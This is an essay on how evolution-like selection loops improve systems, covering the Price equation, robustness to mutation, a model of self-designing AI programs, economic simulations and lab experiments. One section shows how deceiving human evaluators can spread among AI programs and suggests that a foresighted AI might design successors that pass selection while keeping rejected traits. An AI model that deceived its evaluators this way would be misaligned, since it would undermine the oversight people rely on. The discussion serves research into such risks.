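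Two later papers relax the assumption that everyone chooses by the same score. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets individual tastes vary and proves that, under certain conditions, the expected reward still rises in every round. The differing tastes still combine into one overall reward with a maximum, unlike those of the three managers, whose majority votes ranked projects in a circle. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) covers the case in which some people choose pictures maliciously. The reward to genuine users keeps rising as long as it correlates positively with the score that governs the choices. Otherwise it may oscillate and miss the maximum. This is the Price equation's selection term again, with a criterion that only partly matches what users want.

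### Design inside the equation

In biology, copying errors are mostly random with respect to what an organism needs, so selection is usually the only plausible cause of a steady trend. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that this inference fails for culture, because people change what they copy in consistent directions and often on purpose.

Nettle illustrates the point with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. In the first simulation, singers with simple, predictable songs attract more learners, and songs become simpler through selection. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious, so songs become simpler without any selection. In the third, learners prefer virtuosos with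 complicated songs but can't reproduce them fully. Selection favours complexity, yet songs still become simpler because learning removes more complexity than selection adds. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical.

The same difficulty arises with firms and AI systems. Suppose that engineers improve each of the three routines by 0.4 as they copy it. Mean productivity then rises from 2 to 2.73, and more than half of the gain comes from the engineers' changes. If the engineers have a clear objective, the loop depends partly on goal-directed design as well as on selection. No one can tell from the average alone how much each contributed without also tracking which variants spread and how the copies differ from their originals.

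Selection among many variants is also less different from adjusting a single system than it appears. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the Price equation as

Δ*θ* = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**,

where *θ* is a list of traits or parameters, **f** is the force towards better performance, **M** rescales that force, **b** covers other systematic changes and **ξ** is noise. For a population, **f** contains the slopes of fitness against each trait, and **M** records how much the traits vary and how they vary together. When the population bunches tightly around its mean, the slopes become gradients, meaning the rate at which performance changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the parameters along such gradients.

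Frank describes this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that natural selection and the training of one network fit the same accounting, so there is no sharp mathematical line between a population that improves by selection and a single system that improves by adjustment. Findings about one may still not hold for the other, because the forces, noise and supply of variation may differ.

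### Survival of the flattest

Continued improvement requires new variants, but most random changes to a working design make it worse. When such changes are common, the best-performing design may lose to one that tolerates them better.

Suppose a finicky routine has productivity 3 but half of its copies fail completely, while a sturdy routine has productivity 2 and only a tenth of its copies fail. The finicky routine grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per round and the sturdy one by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If they start equally common, the sturdy routine is about six times as common after ten rounds. With more careful copying, so that only 5% of the finicky copies and 1% of the sturdy ones fail, the factors would be 2.85 and 1.98, and the finicky routine would grow faster.

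Biologists picture this as a landscape in which each point is a possible design and the height is its fitness. Mutation scatters offspring around their parents. Offspring from a high, narrow peak mostly land on the low ground around it, whereas those from a lower, broader peak mostly stay high. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the long-run growth rate for a bell-shaped peak as

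*λ* = *f*max × (2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2).

Here *f*max is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of traits that can vary, and *ν* is the square of the ratio of typical mutation size to peak width. With two traits, a narrow peak as wide as a typical mutation keeps 38% of its height, and a broad peak ten times as wide keeps 90%. A narrow peak of height 3 therefore gives a growth rate of about 1.15, and a broad peak of height 2 gives about 1.81. With ten traits, the broad peak keeps 61% of its height and the narrow one less than 1%.

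The name "survival of the flattest" comes from *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, a study by Wilke and colleagues of small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researchers derived pairs of populations from 40 ancestors and exposed one population in each pair to four times the mutation rate of the other. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* re-examines this work and reports that organisms from the high-mutation populations were less fit but more robust, and that they beat their fitter counterparts once the mutation rate in the contests was high enough.

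In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) found the same reversal in living viruses. They let two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus adapt to the same cells for about 100 generations, then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. Population A contained the fastest growers but also many very poor ones, while the clones of population B clustered in the middle. A beat B in direct competition. But when the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, B did better as the dose increased, and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second such chemical also shifted the outcome towards B.

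To check that robustness was the reason, the researchers bred 24 lines from each population, keeping each line as small as possible so that selection could remove few harmful mutations. Fitness fell much further in the lines from A, where the researchers estimated that the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is real, although it needed chemicals that more than tripled the frequency of mutations at the highest doses.

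All of this is consistent with the survival of the fittest if fitness includes robustness to mutation as well as speed of copying, as it does in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. But fitness is then less closely tied to capability, because selection at high rates of change can favor a mediocre design that is easy to alter safely. The simulations in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* suggest that a population can stay on a higher, narrower fitness peak if its genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits, because a change to one gene then disturbs less of the organism.

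### Programs that design their successors

Many current AI systems that adapt over time already involve selection and inheritance, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. But random mutation is a poor model for an AI system that writes its own successor, because mutations are small and roughly reversible, while such a system can produce something quite unlike itself in a single step. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, therefore replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree.

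The tree starts with one program. When a program runs, it proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on its own code, and each successor can propose others in turn. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. They might base the amount on performance at a fixed task or on their own judgement. The process never returns to an earlier point on the tree, so even an exact copy counts as a new program. Harris treats the proposals as mechanical consequences of the code and sees no benefit in attributing intentions to the programs. The model is thus at least a potential self-improvement loop, with no assumption that any program has a coherent goal.

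Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose that the root has one possible successor, which has one possible successor of its own, and so on, each half as fit as the last. Mean fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is only ever one possible successor. Harris acknowledges that it may seem odd for a capable system to design worse successors, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

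Long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. It is the limit, if one exists, of the geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness in each generation, as the number of generations grows.

Suppose lineage A scores 3 in the first generation and 1 in every later one, while lineage B scores 1 in the first and 2 in every later one. If both start at size 1, A is three times as large as B after one generation. After three generations B leads by 4 to 3, and after ten by 512 to 3. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B takes over even though its founder was less fit and an evaluator who looked only at the first generation would have chosen A.

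A program's exponent can't be higher than that of any of its ancestors, because the program's descendants are also the ancestor's descendants. If the exponents all exist, any branch whose exponent falls below the root's will dwindle to a negligible share of the population. In one of Harris's examples, every program has a slightly better and a slightly worse successor, equally likely to appear, and the differences halve with each generation. Fitness starts at 1 and can approach 2, but only along the line that takes the better step every time. A single worse step permanently lowers the exponent, so the share of the population descended from that step eventually dwindles too.

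Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. One candidate is that every program has at least a fixed chance *η* of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Long-run growth is then at least *η* times the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach. If *η* is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, the guaranteed minimum is only 1. Mean fitness may also rise and fall forever.

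A stronger condition does guarantee convergence. Every program must have a chance of at least *η* of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. Fitness must also have an upper limit. Mean fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to that value.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose that the limit is 10 and *η* is 0.05, and divide the population into locked programs with fitness above 9.6 and all the rest. At least 5% of the offspring of any unlocked program with fitness above 9.6 join the first group. Since the program's fitness is at most 10, it adds at most 9.5 offspring to the second group. Every other program in the second group has a fitness of at most 9.6. The second group therefore grows by a factor of at most 9.6 per generation, while locked programs with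 fitness 9.8 grow by a factor of 9.8. The locked programs gain on the rest by a factor of about eight every hundred generations, and eventually take over. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 10.

The population that is guaranteed to reach the maximum consists almost entirely of programs that no longer design anything new. A shrinking minority may still find improvements, which locked copies then preserve. Locking also requires a program's fitness to stay the same forever, so people must keep judging it by the same standard. The theorem therefore covers only loops with a fixed criterion. Exact copies are much easier to make in software than in biology, and some AI agents that rewrite their own code have archives of earlier versions, which serve a similar purpose.

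If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees much less. Mean fitness will reach arbitrarily high values at some times, but a large part of the population may have very low fitness, or none. This happens if each new fittest member is so successful that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, but most of those successors are failures. Harris leaves open whether mean fitness could keep returning to low levels.

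### When deception raises fitness

Fitness in Harris's model is whatever earns a program computing power, which may differ from what people want. To study the difference, Harris treats fitness as the sum of a contribution from genuine capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. The two traits are inherited independently, so a deceptive program is no more or less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values.

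Suppose capability can add up to 6 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 4. An honest program with full capability has fitness 6, whereas a less capable one that scores 5 for capability and 3 for deception has fitness 8. If both only copy themselves, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a third each generation, so from equal numbers it reaches almost 18 to 1 after ten. But the maximum fitness of 10 requires 6 for capability and 4 for deception, so the population ends up close to both limits. Deception spreads because it brings a program more computing power, even if no program wants to deceive anyone.

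The Price equation gives a weaker version of the result without locking. Selection favors any trait that covaries positively with fitness, so it will favor deception if deception brings a program more resources than it uses up. If evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut off their resources, the covariance would be negative and selection would work against deception. Harris's conclusion therefore depends on deception producing a net gain in resources, which is plausible when people allocate resources based on conversations with the systems.

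Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs might still exploit flaws in the measure, but selection would no longer specifically favour fooling human judges. If usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, average usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness. But even with a good measure, if a single very unfit program could cause a catastrophe, expected usefulness could be terrible although almost every program was close to maximum fitness.

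Harris's programs can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what others do. A program may happen to be good at designing successors for a particular test, but it can't adjust its designs when its rivals are winning or the evaluators change the test. An AI system that could foresee how people would select among its successors might design them to pass while preserving traits that the evaluators would have rejected. Capability and deception would then probably not evolve independently, since a more capable designer could also be better at producing successors that deceive. The tree also can't represent two lineages merging or borrowing from each other, as happens when AI developers reuse published code.

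## Simulated firms and markets

Firms copy their rivals, usually because their managers want to make money, so it is hard to tell how much of an industry's improvement comes from managers' intentions and how much from unprofitable firms closing. Economists have approached the problem by imagining firms with no intentions, working out what would still happen, and then adding the intentions back.

### Survivors without a plan

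Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look far-sighted but were merely lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

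Firms need profit to keep running. Textbooks usually assume that a firm maximizes its profit, but Alchian argued that this gives a manager no guidance when the future is uncertain, because each action then has a range of possible outcomes. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, whatever its owner's reasoning. It can do this by being better than its actual competitors, even if it and they are all far from the best possible.

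An industry can therefore respond to events even when none of its members do. Suppose half the firms in an industry use ten workers per machine and the other half use six, so the average is eight. Wages rise, and every employer tells a survey that this hasn't affected hiring. But a third of the firms that use ten workers go out of business, and the average among the remaining firms falls to 7.6. An economist who assumed that employers use less labour when it becomes more expensive would have correctly predicted the direction of the change.

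Gary Becker made a similar argument about consumers in 1962. Suppose households each have $100 and decide at random how much of it to spend on bread. At $2 a loaf, each buys between 0 and 50 loaves, with an average of 25. At $4, the average is 12.5. Demand falls as the price rises, as in textbook economics, even though these households have no preferences.

If random behaviour can produce the same totals as careful planning, the totals are poor evidence for or against planning. *One analogy can hide another* notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization both claim that Alchian's paper supports their side.

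Survival is also weak evidence of ability. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years. A century-old firm may therefore owe its age to luck, and nobody can tell whether it does without knowing how many firms started.

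The travellers are a case of subset selection, so traffic can never end up on a better road than the best one somebody happened to pick. In Alchian's fuller account, firms also copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Some copy badly and stumble on an improvement, which others then copy. Imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection, so gains can build on earlier gains. Alchian was more doubtful about trial and error by a single firm. He compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

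Friedrich Hayek argued that a market has no goal of its own. He reasoned that a household or a firm arranges its resources to serve one set of ends, ranked by importance, while a market has no such ranking. A baker and a customer can both gain from a sale without agreeing about what matters or even knowing each other's purposes. Profit is the market's criterion, but it ranks firms only by what customers happen to pay for.

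### Firms that search when profits are low

In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls how these ideas became a working model. Researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology had observed large companies and found that they set prices and output mostly by standard procedures, without calculating the best choice each time. But the researchers had not used this finding to explain whole industries, and firms in evolutionary models of industries followed whatever rules made the mathematics convenient. Winter wondered what would happen if the firms in such a model behaved more like real ones.

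The answer took the form of simulations, which Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, set out at length. In their model of economic growth, all firms make the same product and differ in their techniques, meaning how much labour and machinery they need for each unit. A simulated year goes as follows:

1. Each firm produces as much as its machines allow, pays the going wage and works out its return on capital.
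2. A firm with an acceptable return keeps its technique and doesn't look for another.
3. A firm with a lower return either searches among techniques close to its own or imitates another firm. It switches only if the new technique would be more profitable at the current wage.
4. Firms buy machines with the profits they retain, so the more profitable ones grow faster.

Suppose a machine costs $20 and makes goods worth $10 a year. A firm with 100 machines pays $8 a year in wages for each, so it makes $2 per machine, a return of 10%. If the lowest return it accepts is 15%, it searches for a better technique. It stops when it finds one that cuts wages to $7 per machine, which raises the return to 15%. The year's profit of $300 buys 15 machines, and if 5% of its machines wear out each year, the firm ends the year with 110. A rival that also has 100 machines but pays $9 in wages for each earns only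 enough to replace the five that wear out. If nothing else changed, the first firm would have about 259 machines after ten years and its rival would still have 100.

But as firms expand, they compete for workers, and wages rise. At a wage bill of $8 per machine, the first firm's return falls back to 10%, and it has to search again. The industry keeps improving because its growth makes each technique less profitable, though no firm set out to make the industry more productive.

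Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976), in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model*, had calibrated an earlier version to US data, with the benchmark being the figures for 1909 to 1949 that the economist Robert Solow had used to measure technical progress. In the simulations, output per worker, machinery per worker and wages all rose at roughly the real rates. The usual growth-theory equation, in which output depends smoothly on capital and labour, also fitted the simulated figures well, although no firm in the model used it.

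This shows that firms following simple rules could have produced growth like that of the United States. It is weak evidence that they did, since the researchers chose the model's settings with the US figures in mind, and a model of perfectly rational firms can also match them. Winter complains that economists count such successes in favour of the standard theory when evolutionary theory predicts the same thing. For the same reason, they should not count in favour of evolutionary theory when the standard theory also predicts them.

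The simulated firms have goals too. When they compare techniques, they always prefer the more profitable one. But they don't consider the future, including next year's wages, their rivals' next moves and whether a search today would make a later one easier. The model therefore removes planning and optimization from the loop but keeps a simple, consistent test inside each firm. It also depends on the modellers having put better techniques within reach of the current ones. Searching never gets easier with practice, so the improvement isn't recursive.

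### When selection favours the better routine

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could safely treat firms as profit maximizers, because competition would eliminate those that weren't. Winter tested this claim in a dissertation completed in 1964, using simple models of an evolving industry, and found that it depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

One condition is that firms keep their routines long enough for competition to raise average productivity. Suppose one routine has a productivity of 3 and another has 1, and every firm picks between them at random each year. Firms with the better routine make more money and expand, but the following year half of them switch to the worse one and use their new machines with it. Average productivity stays at about 2 however strong the competition is.

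For better routines to spread, profitable firms must also expand. If the owners of the better firm spend its profits on yachts, while the owners of the worse one borrow to build new factories, the worse routine will spread. In the Price equation, productivity then has no positive covariance with growth.

Even when both conditions hold, selection may lower an industry's average performance. Silverberg and Verspagen (1995) point out in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth* that Fisher's theorem that average fitness never falls holds only if each variant's fitness is constant. In markets, a firm's success often depends on what other firms are doing.

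Selection for faster-growing firms can lower an industry's average growth. Suppose firms can advertise to win customers from one another. If nobody advertises, every firm grows by 10% a year. A lone advertiser grows by 15%. But each advertiser takes customers from everyone else, so if a share *x* of the industry advertises, advertisers grow by 15 − 10*x* per cent and the others by 10 − 10*x* per cent. Advertisers always grow five percentage points faster, so they take over. As they do, average growth, which is 10 − 5*x* per cent, falls from 10% to 5%.

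### Traders who bid at random

The firms in these simulations compare profits. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that make random offers without comparing profits.

Their market was a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. They measured success by allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest gain possible. Suppose three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $3, and three sellers can supply it at costs of $2, $5 and $9. The gain is largest when only the first two buyers and the first two sellers trade. The goods are then worth $18 to the buyers and cost $7 to supply, a gain of $11. If all six people trade, the goods are worth $21 and cost $16, so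 the gain is only $5 and efficiency is 45%.

Unconstrained programs often end up in the second situation, since a buyer may pay $12 for something worth $3. Gode and Sunder therefore also ran a version in which programs still made random offers but could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. In the example, the seller with a cost of $9 can now trade only with the buyer who values the good at $10, at a price between $9 and $10. A seller with a lower cost will usually have sold to that buyer first.

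With this constraint, efficiency rose to nearly 100%. Without it, the programs did not reach an efficient allocation, whereas human traders in the same kind of auction come close to one. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the auction's structure, not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder had also reported that prices converged towards equilibrium, the level at which buyers want as many units as sellers want to supply, but Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices did not converge. In simulations of the constrained programs, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people who had already traded for a few periods. It was 1.74 for a program that estimated from past offers which prices others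 would accept, and then chose the most profitable one. Stable prices thus seem to need some learning, though much less than full rationality.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the constraint as a budget constraint that is part of the market's rules. A budget limits what buyers can pay, regardless of what the good is worth to them. A buyer with $50 who values a good at $10 can bid $30 but has no reason to. To enforce Gode and Sunder's constraint, a market's organizers would have to find out each buyer's private valuation and confiscate any extra cash. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore attribute the constraint to the traders. It amounts to individual rationality, which here means never agreeing to a trade that makes you worse off. They add that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had proved in 1975 that, under weak conditions, random proposals lead to an efficient allocation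 if everyone follows this rule.

The critics are right about the constraint, and it changes what the experiment shows. The programs have no strategy, memory or foresight, but each has a fixed value for the good and never trades at a loss. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* describes them as improving their utility without maximizing it. An efficient allocation therefore requires very little of individual traders beyond some consistent preferences. They don't need a shared goal, since buyers gain from lower prices and sellers from higher ones.

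The auction also doesn't improve from one trading period to the next, as a self-improvement loop would have to. Each period begins with the same values and costs, and the programs store nothing from earlier periods, so the hundredth period is no more efficient on average than the first. The auction moves existing goods to the traders who value them most, but it doesn't make goods cheaper to produce or traders better at trading.

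### Organizations with several goals

A trade in the constrained auction needs the consent of both parties, and neither will accept a loss. Wentworth's committee of subagents applied the same rule to changes in a design. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) simulated organizations that work this way and found that they can stall.

Each simulated organization faces 24 yes-or-no decisions, and every decision affects every goal. The effects are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each goal, and performance is the average over all decisions and goals. In each of 250 rounds, a department tries reversing one decision. The organization keeps the change only if it improves performance on at least one goal and doesn't reduce it on any other.

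Performance rose from about 0.5 to 0.66 with one goal, reached only about 0.58 with two, and did not improve with eight.

A short calculation accounts for these figures when the decisions don't affect one another. The better of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so an organization with one goal should reach about 0.67. With two goals, one option is better on both half the time, and the organization then ends up with that option and scores 2/3 on average. Otherwise it keeps its starting option, which scores 1/2 on average. The overall average is 0.58. With *G* goals it is 1/2 + 1/(3 × 2^*G*), or 0.501 for eight goals.

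The same method gives the results of two alternatives. The organization could pursue only one goal, or it could add up the effects on all its goals and choose the option with the higher total.

| Number of goals | Any goal can veto a change | Pursue one goal only | Add up all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

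In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, an organization with eight goals does better by ignoring seven of them than by giving each a veto, even when its performance is measured on all eight. It does best by adding the goals together, which means acting on a coherent goal. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem would be trivial if managers could do this, but they assume that managers can't, citing evidence that people struggle to combine even different categories of their own spending. Their results are therefore about how best to manage without a coherent goal, and give no reason to avoid having one.

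They compared three ways to restart the search in organizations whose decisions do affect one another: pursuing a single goal throughout, giving each department its own goal or goals, and pursuing one goal at a time but changing it periodically. All three beat the veto rule. With four goals, the three methods did about equally well. With eight, dividing the goals among departments did best, because it was the only method that pursued every goal at once.

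Each time the goal changed, overall performance dropped sharply because the organization sacrificed some of what it had achieved on the previous goal. Coherence arguments rely on this kind of waste, yet the organization that rotated goals still did better than the one that never switched. But with eight goals and a switch every 32 rounds, it had too little time between switches to make much progress on any of them.

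The best method also depends on how the goals are related. Sticking to one goal works best when the goals tend to rise together, because pursuing one improves the others. When goals conflict, sticking to one damages the rest, and rotating among them works better. Dividing goals among departments works less well when the departments' decisions are closely linked, because each department keeps undoing the others' work. These patterns held for larger and smaller organizations, for up to 16 goals, and when managers occasionally changed a quarter of all decisions at once.

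### Several tests instead of one

Conflicting goals stall the search if a change must satisfy all of them, but keep it going if satisfying any one is enough. A committee of ten that requires unanimity approves only about one random change in a thousand. If one member's approval were enough, it would reject only about one in a thousand.

Levinthal's chapter *Selection* argues that organizations pay too little attention to this second kind of diversity. Managers like to encourage varied ideas, but the variety makes little difference if the organization judges them all by the same criteria. In Levinthal's example from the disk-drive industry, makers of desktop computers saw little value in smaller, lighter drives, while the new makers of laptops were enthusiastic. A manufacturer that judged designs only by what desktop makers wanted would have dropped the smaller drives.

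Several tests therefore help when different variants can succeed in different places, as drives can in different computers, but hinder when a single design has to pass them all. Keeping different variants for different tests is hard to sustain inside one organization, because a hierarchy usually allocates the money and one person has difficulty applying several conflicting standards. It also takes more resources, since each surviving variant needs some, and a loop that keeps nearly every variant does little selection.

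The timing of a test can matter as much as the number of tests. According to Levinthal, selection is "intelligent" only if what is selected stays much the same afterwards, but new projects are still developing when someone has to decide whether to fund them. In a 2007 study, Levinthal and Posen compared developing a product's technology first with developing its technology, manufacturing and marketing together. Technology-first projects progress quickly and are more likely to survive an early review. But their early results predict their final results less well, and among the projects that survive, those developed as a whole perform better on average. An early review can therefore favour the approach whose survivors turn out worse, even when the reviewers measure current performance correctly.

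## Laboratory experiments on people and microbes

Whoever writes a simulation decides how many better techniques there are to find. In a laboratory, physics or biology determines that number, while researchers still control much of what the participants know and want. In one series of experiments, people tried to improve a device they barely understood. Another experiment has followed bacteria, which have no aims, for more than 80,000 generations.

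### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which French university students tried to speed up a wheel rolling down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, but moving the top weight outwards gives it a better start, so the fastest arrangements balance the two.

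Each student had five tries and saw the wheel's speed after each one. The next student in the chain received the last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers ran 14 chains of five students, and paid students more for faster wheels, including the first two their successor built. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. Each chain had only 25 tries, about one for every 800 possible arrangements.

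Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47, so understanding had not improved as the wheels got faster. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Wheel speed rose at about the same rate, but the theories narrowed what people tried. Students who were told to keep weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and did worse than others on questions about off-centre weights.

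Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, disputed the conclusion. They had noticed that one of the test's three possible answers, "no difference", was never correct, according to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of how the study came about. Students who assumed each answer was right about equally often would have chosen it a third of the time. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In the new experiment, students' understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

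Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in 18 chains, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheels again got faster. Scores on the original ten questions, without the "no difference" option, rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was poor, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare them.

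The faulty answer option would have lowered scores at every position in the chain, so it can't easily explain why they stayed flat, although it could have hidden a small rise. The later experiments make it likely that people learned something, but they don't show that this learning made the wheels faster, since people may learn from handling better wheels. In the original experiment, passing on explicit theories didn't make the wheels any faster. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* gives reasoning a larger role when people receive only partial or degraded information, because they can then reconstruct a good solution they couldn't copy.

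The students were all clearly trying to make the wheel faster, and a display showed them whether they had succeeded. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes an outside commentator's objection that learners "do not tinker at random", and the students did avoid arrangements that would obviously fail.

Students pursuing the goal also did most of the sorting between good and bad designs. The procedure did not favour good wheels, because students passed on their last two arrangements, not their best two. When Högberg and colleagues had one group pass on its best two, the results were much the same. Everyone except the last person in a chain had exactly one successor, so no student's design could spread at the expense of another's. In the Price equation's terms, the gain from one student to the next came through transmission, because each student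 changed the inherited design in a direction they wanted. The experiment therefore removes most of the understanding from a self-improvement loop but keeps a simple, shared goal.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that also removes the goal. He started with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from one ancestor. Every day, according to MSU Today's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*, someone moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh liquid containing glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the next day. Growing back a hundredfold takes six to seven doublings, so the bacteria go through about 2,400 generations a year.

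A lineage that multiplies more before the transfer makes up more of the 1% that moves on, without anyone inspecting the cells or choosing among them. People keep the loop running and had recorded more than 12,000 transfers by the end of 2024, but the bacteria supply the variants, and growth in the flask determines which ones spread.

The researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria together with their ancestor. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) gives the formula as the logarithm of one strain's growth divided by the logarithm of the other's. If the ancestor doubles five times while its descendant doubles eight times, the descendant's relative fitness is 8/5, or 1.6.

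Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013, Wiser and colleagues compared two curves that could describe the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at a maximum, while the other, a power law, rises forever, but more and more slowly. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We’ve Learned about Evolution from the LTEE* reports that the power law fitted significantly better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the next 30,000, whereas the other curve consistently underestimated the improvement.

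To illustrate such a curve with round numbers, suppose that relative fitness after *t* generations follows the power law (1 + 0.005*t*)^0.1. It reaches 1.59 after 20,000 generations and 1.74 after 50,000. The first rise of 0.1 takes about 320 generations, but the rise from 1.6 to 1.7 takes about 18,000. Fitness keeps rising, but each gain of the same size takes more generations than the last. This is the opposite of Sunehag's criterion for recursive improvement, which is that a comparable gain should take less work.

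The reason the gains shrink is less certain. The experiment's researchers produced a curve of the right shape with a model in which beneficial mutations compete with one another and each adds less to an already fit cell. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve by itself does little to distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations don't affect one another directly.

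The experiment is still running. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) announced its return to Michigan State University after some years in Texas and reported that a colleague had just frozen samples from generation 82,500. At generation 80,000, Jeffrey Barrick, who now leads the experiment, was "pretty sure" that fitness was at a record high, but he left it to future tests to show which population was fittest at using glucose.

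The recent paper *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* complicates the idea of a single fitness value. It re-examined five mutations that had helped the early populations and that biologists had regarded as beneficial in all circumstances. How much each mutation helped depended on how common it was, so Fisher's theorem need not hold here. Fink and Manhart add that the choice of fitness formula can change which of two mutants ranks higher, so fitness figures from different laboratories may not be comparable.

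### What the bacteria got better at

The fitness curve measures a narrow capability, growth in one kind of flask. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* tested four antibiotics and found that the bacteria had tended to lose resistance to all of them after 50,000 generations without exposure. A system can thus improve for decades by its criterion while getting worse at things the criterion doesn't measure.

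The constant environment also helps explain why the gains are slow. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, bacteria that evolved with scarce nitrogen became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations. The long-term populations, whose food limits them in a different way, took at least 20,000 generations to gain that much. Bacteria that spent 1,000 generations in the long-term experiment's conditions showed no significant change. A new environment may therefore speed up a loop by making large improvements available again, although the comparison is rough because the starting strains and conditions differed.

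The largest innovation in the long-term experiment was the ability to eat citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Citrate had been in the flasks from the start, where it helps make iron available. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it. This gave them a plentiful food that their competitors couldn't use, and the flask turned visibly cloudier. But their metabolism was suited to glucose and at first processed citrate poorly.

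So a loop without a goal can produce a new ability as well as refine an old one, but this happened in only one of the 12 populations. Barrick reported that the other 11 still couldn't use citrate at generation 80,000, after close to 880,000 generations combined. An engineer who wanted bacteria to eat citrate would have known that the food was there, but selection couldn't favor citrate use until a cell could already use a little of it.

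### Selection for the capacity to improve

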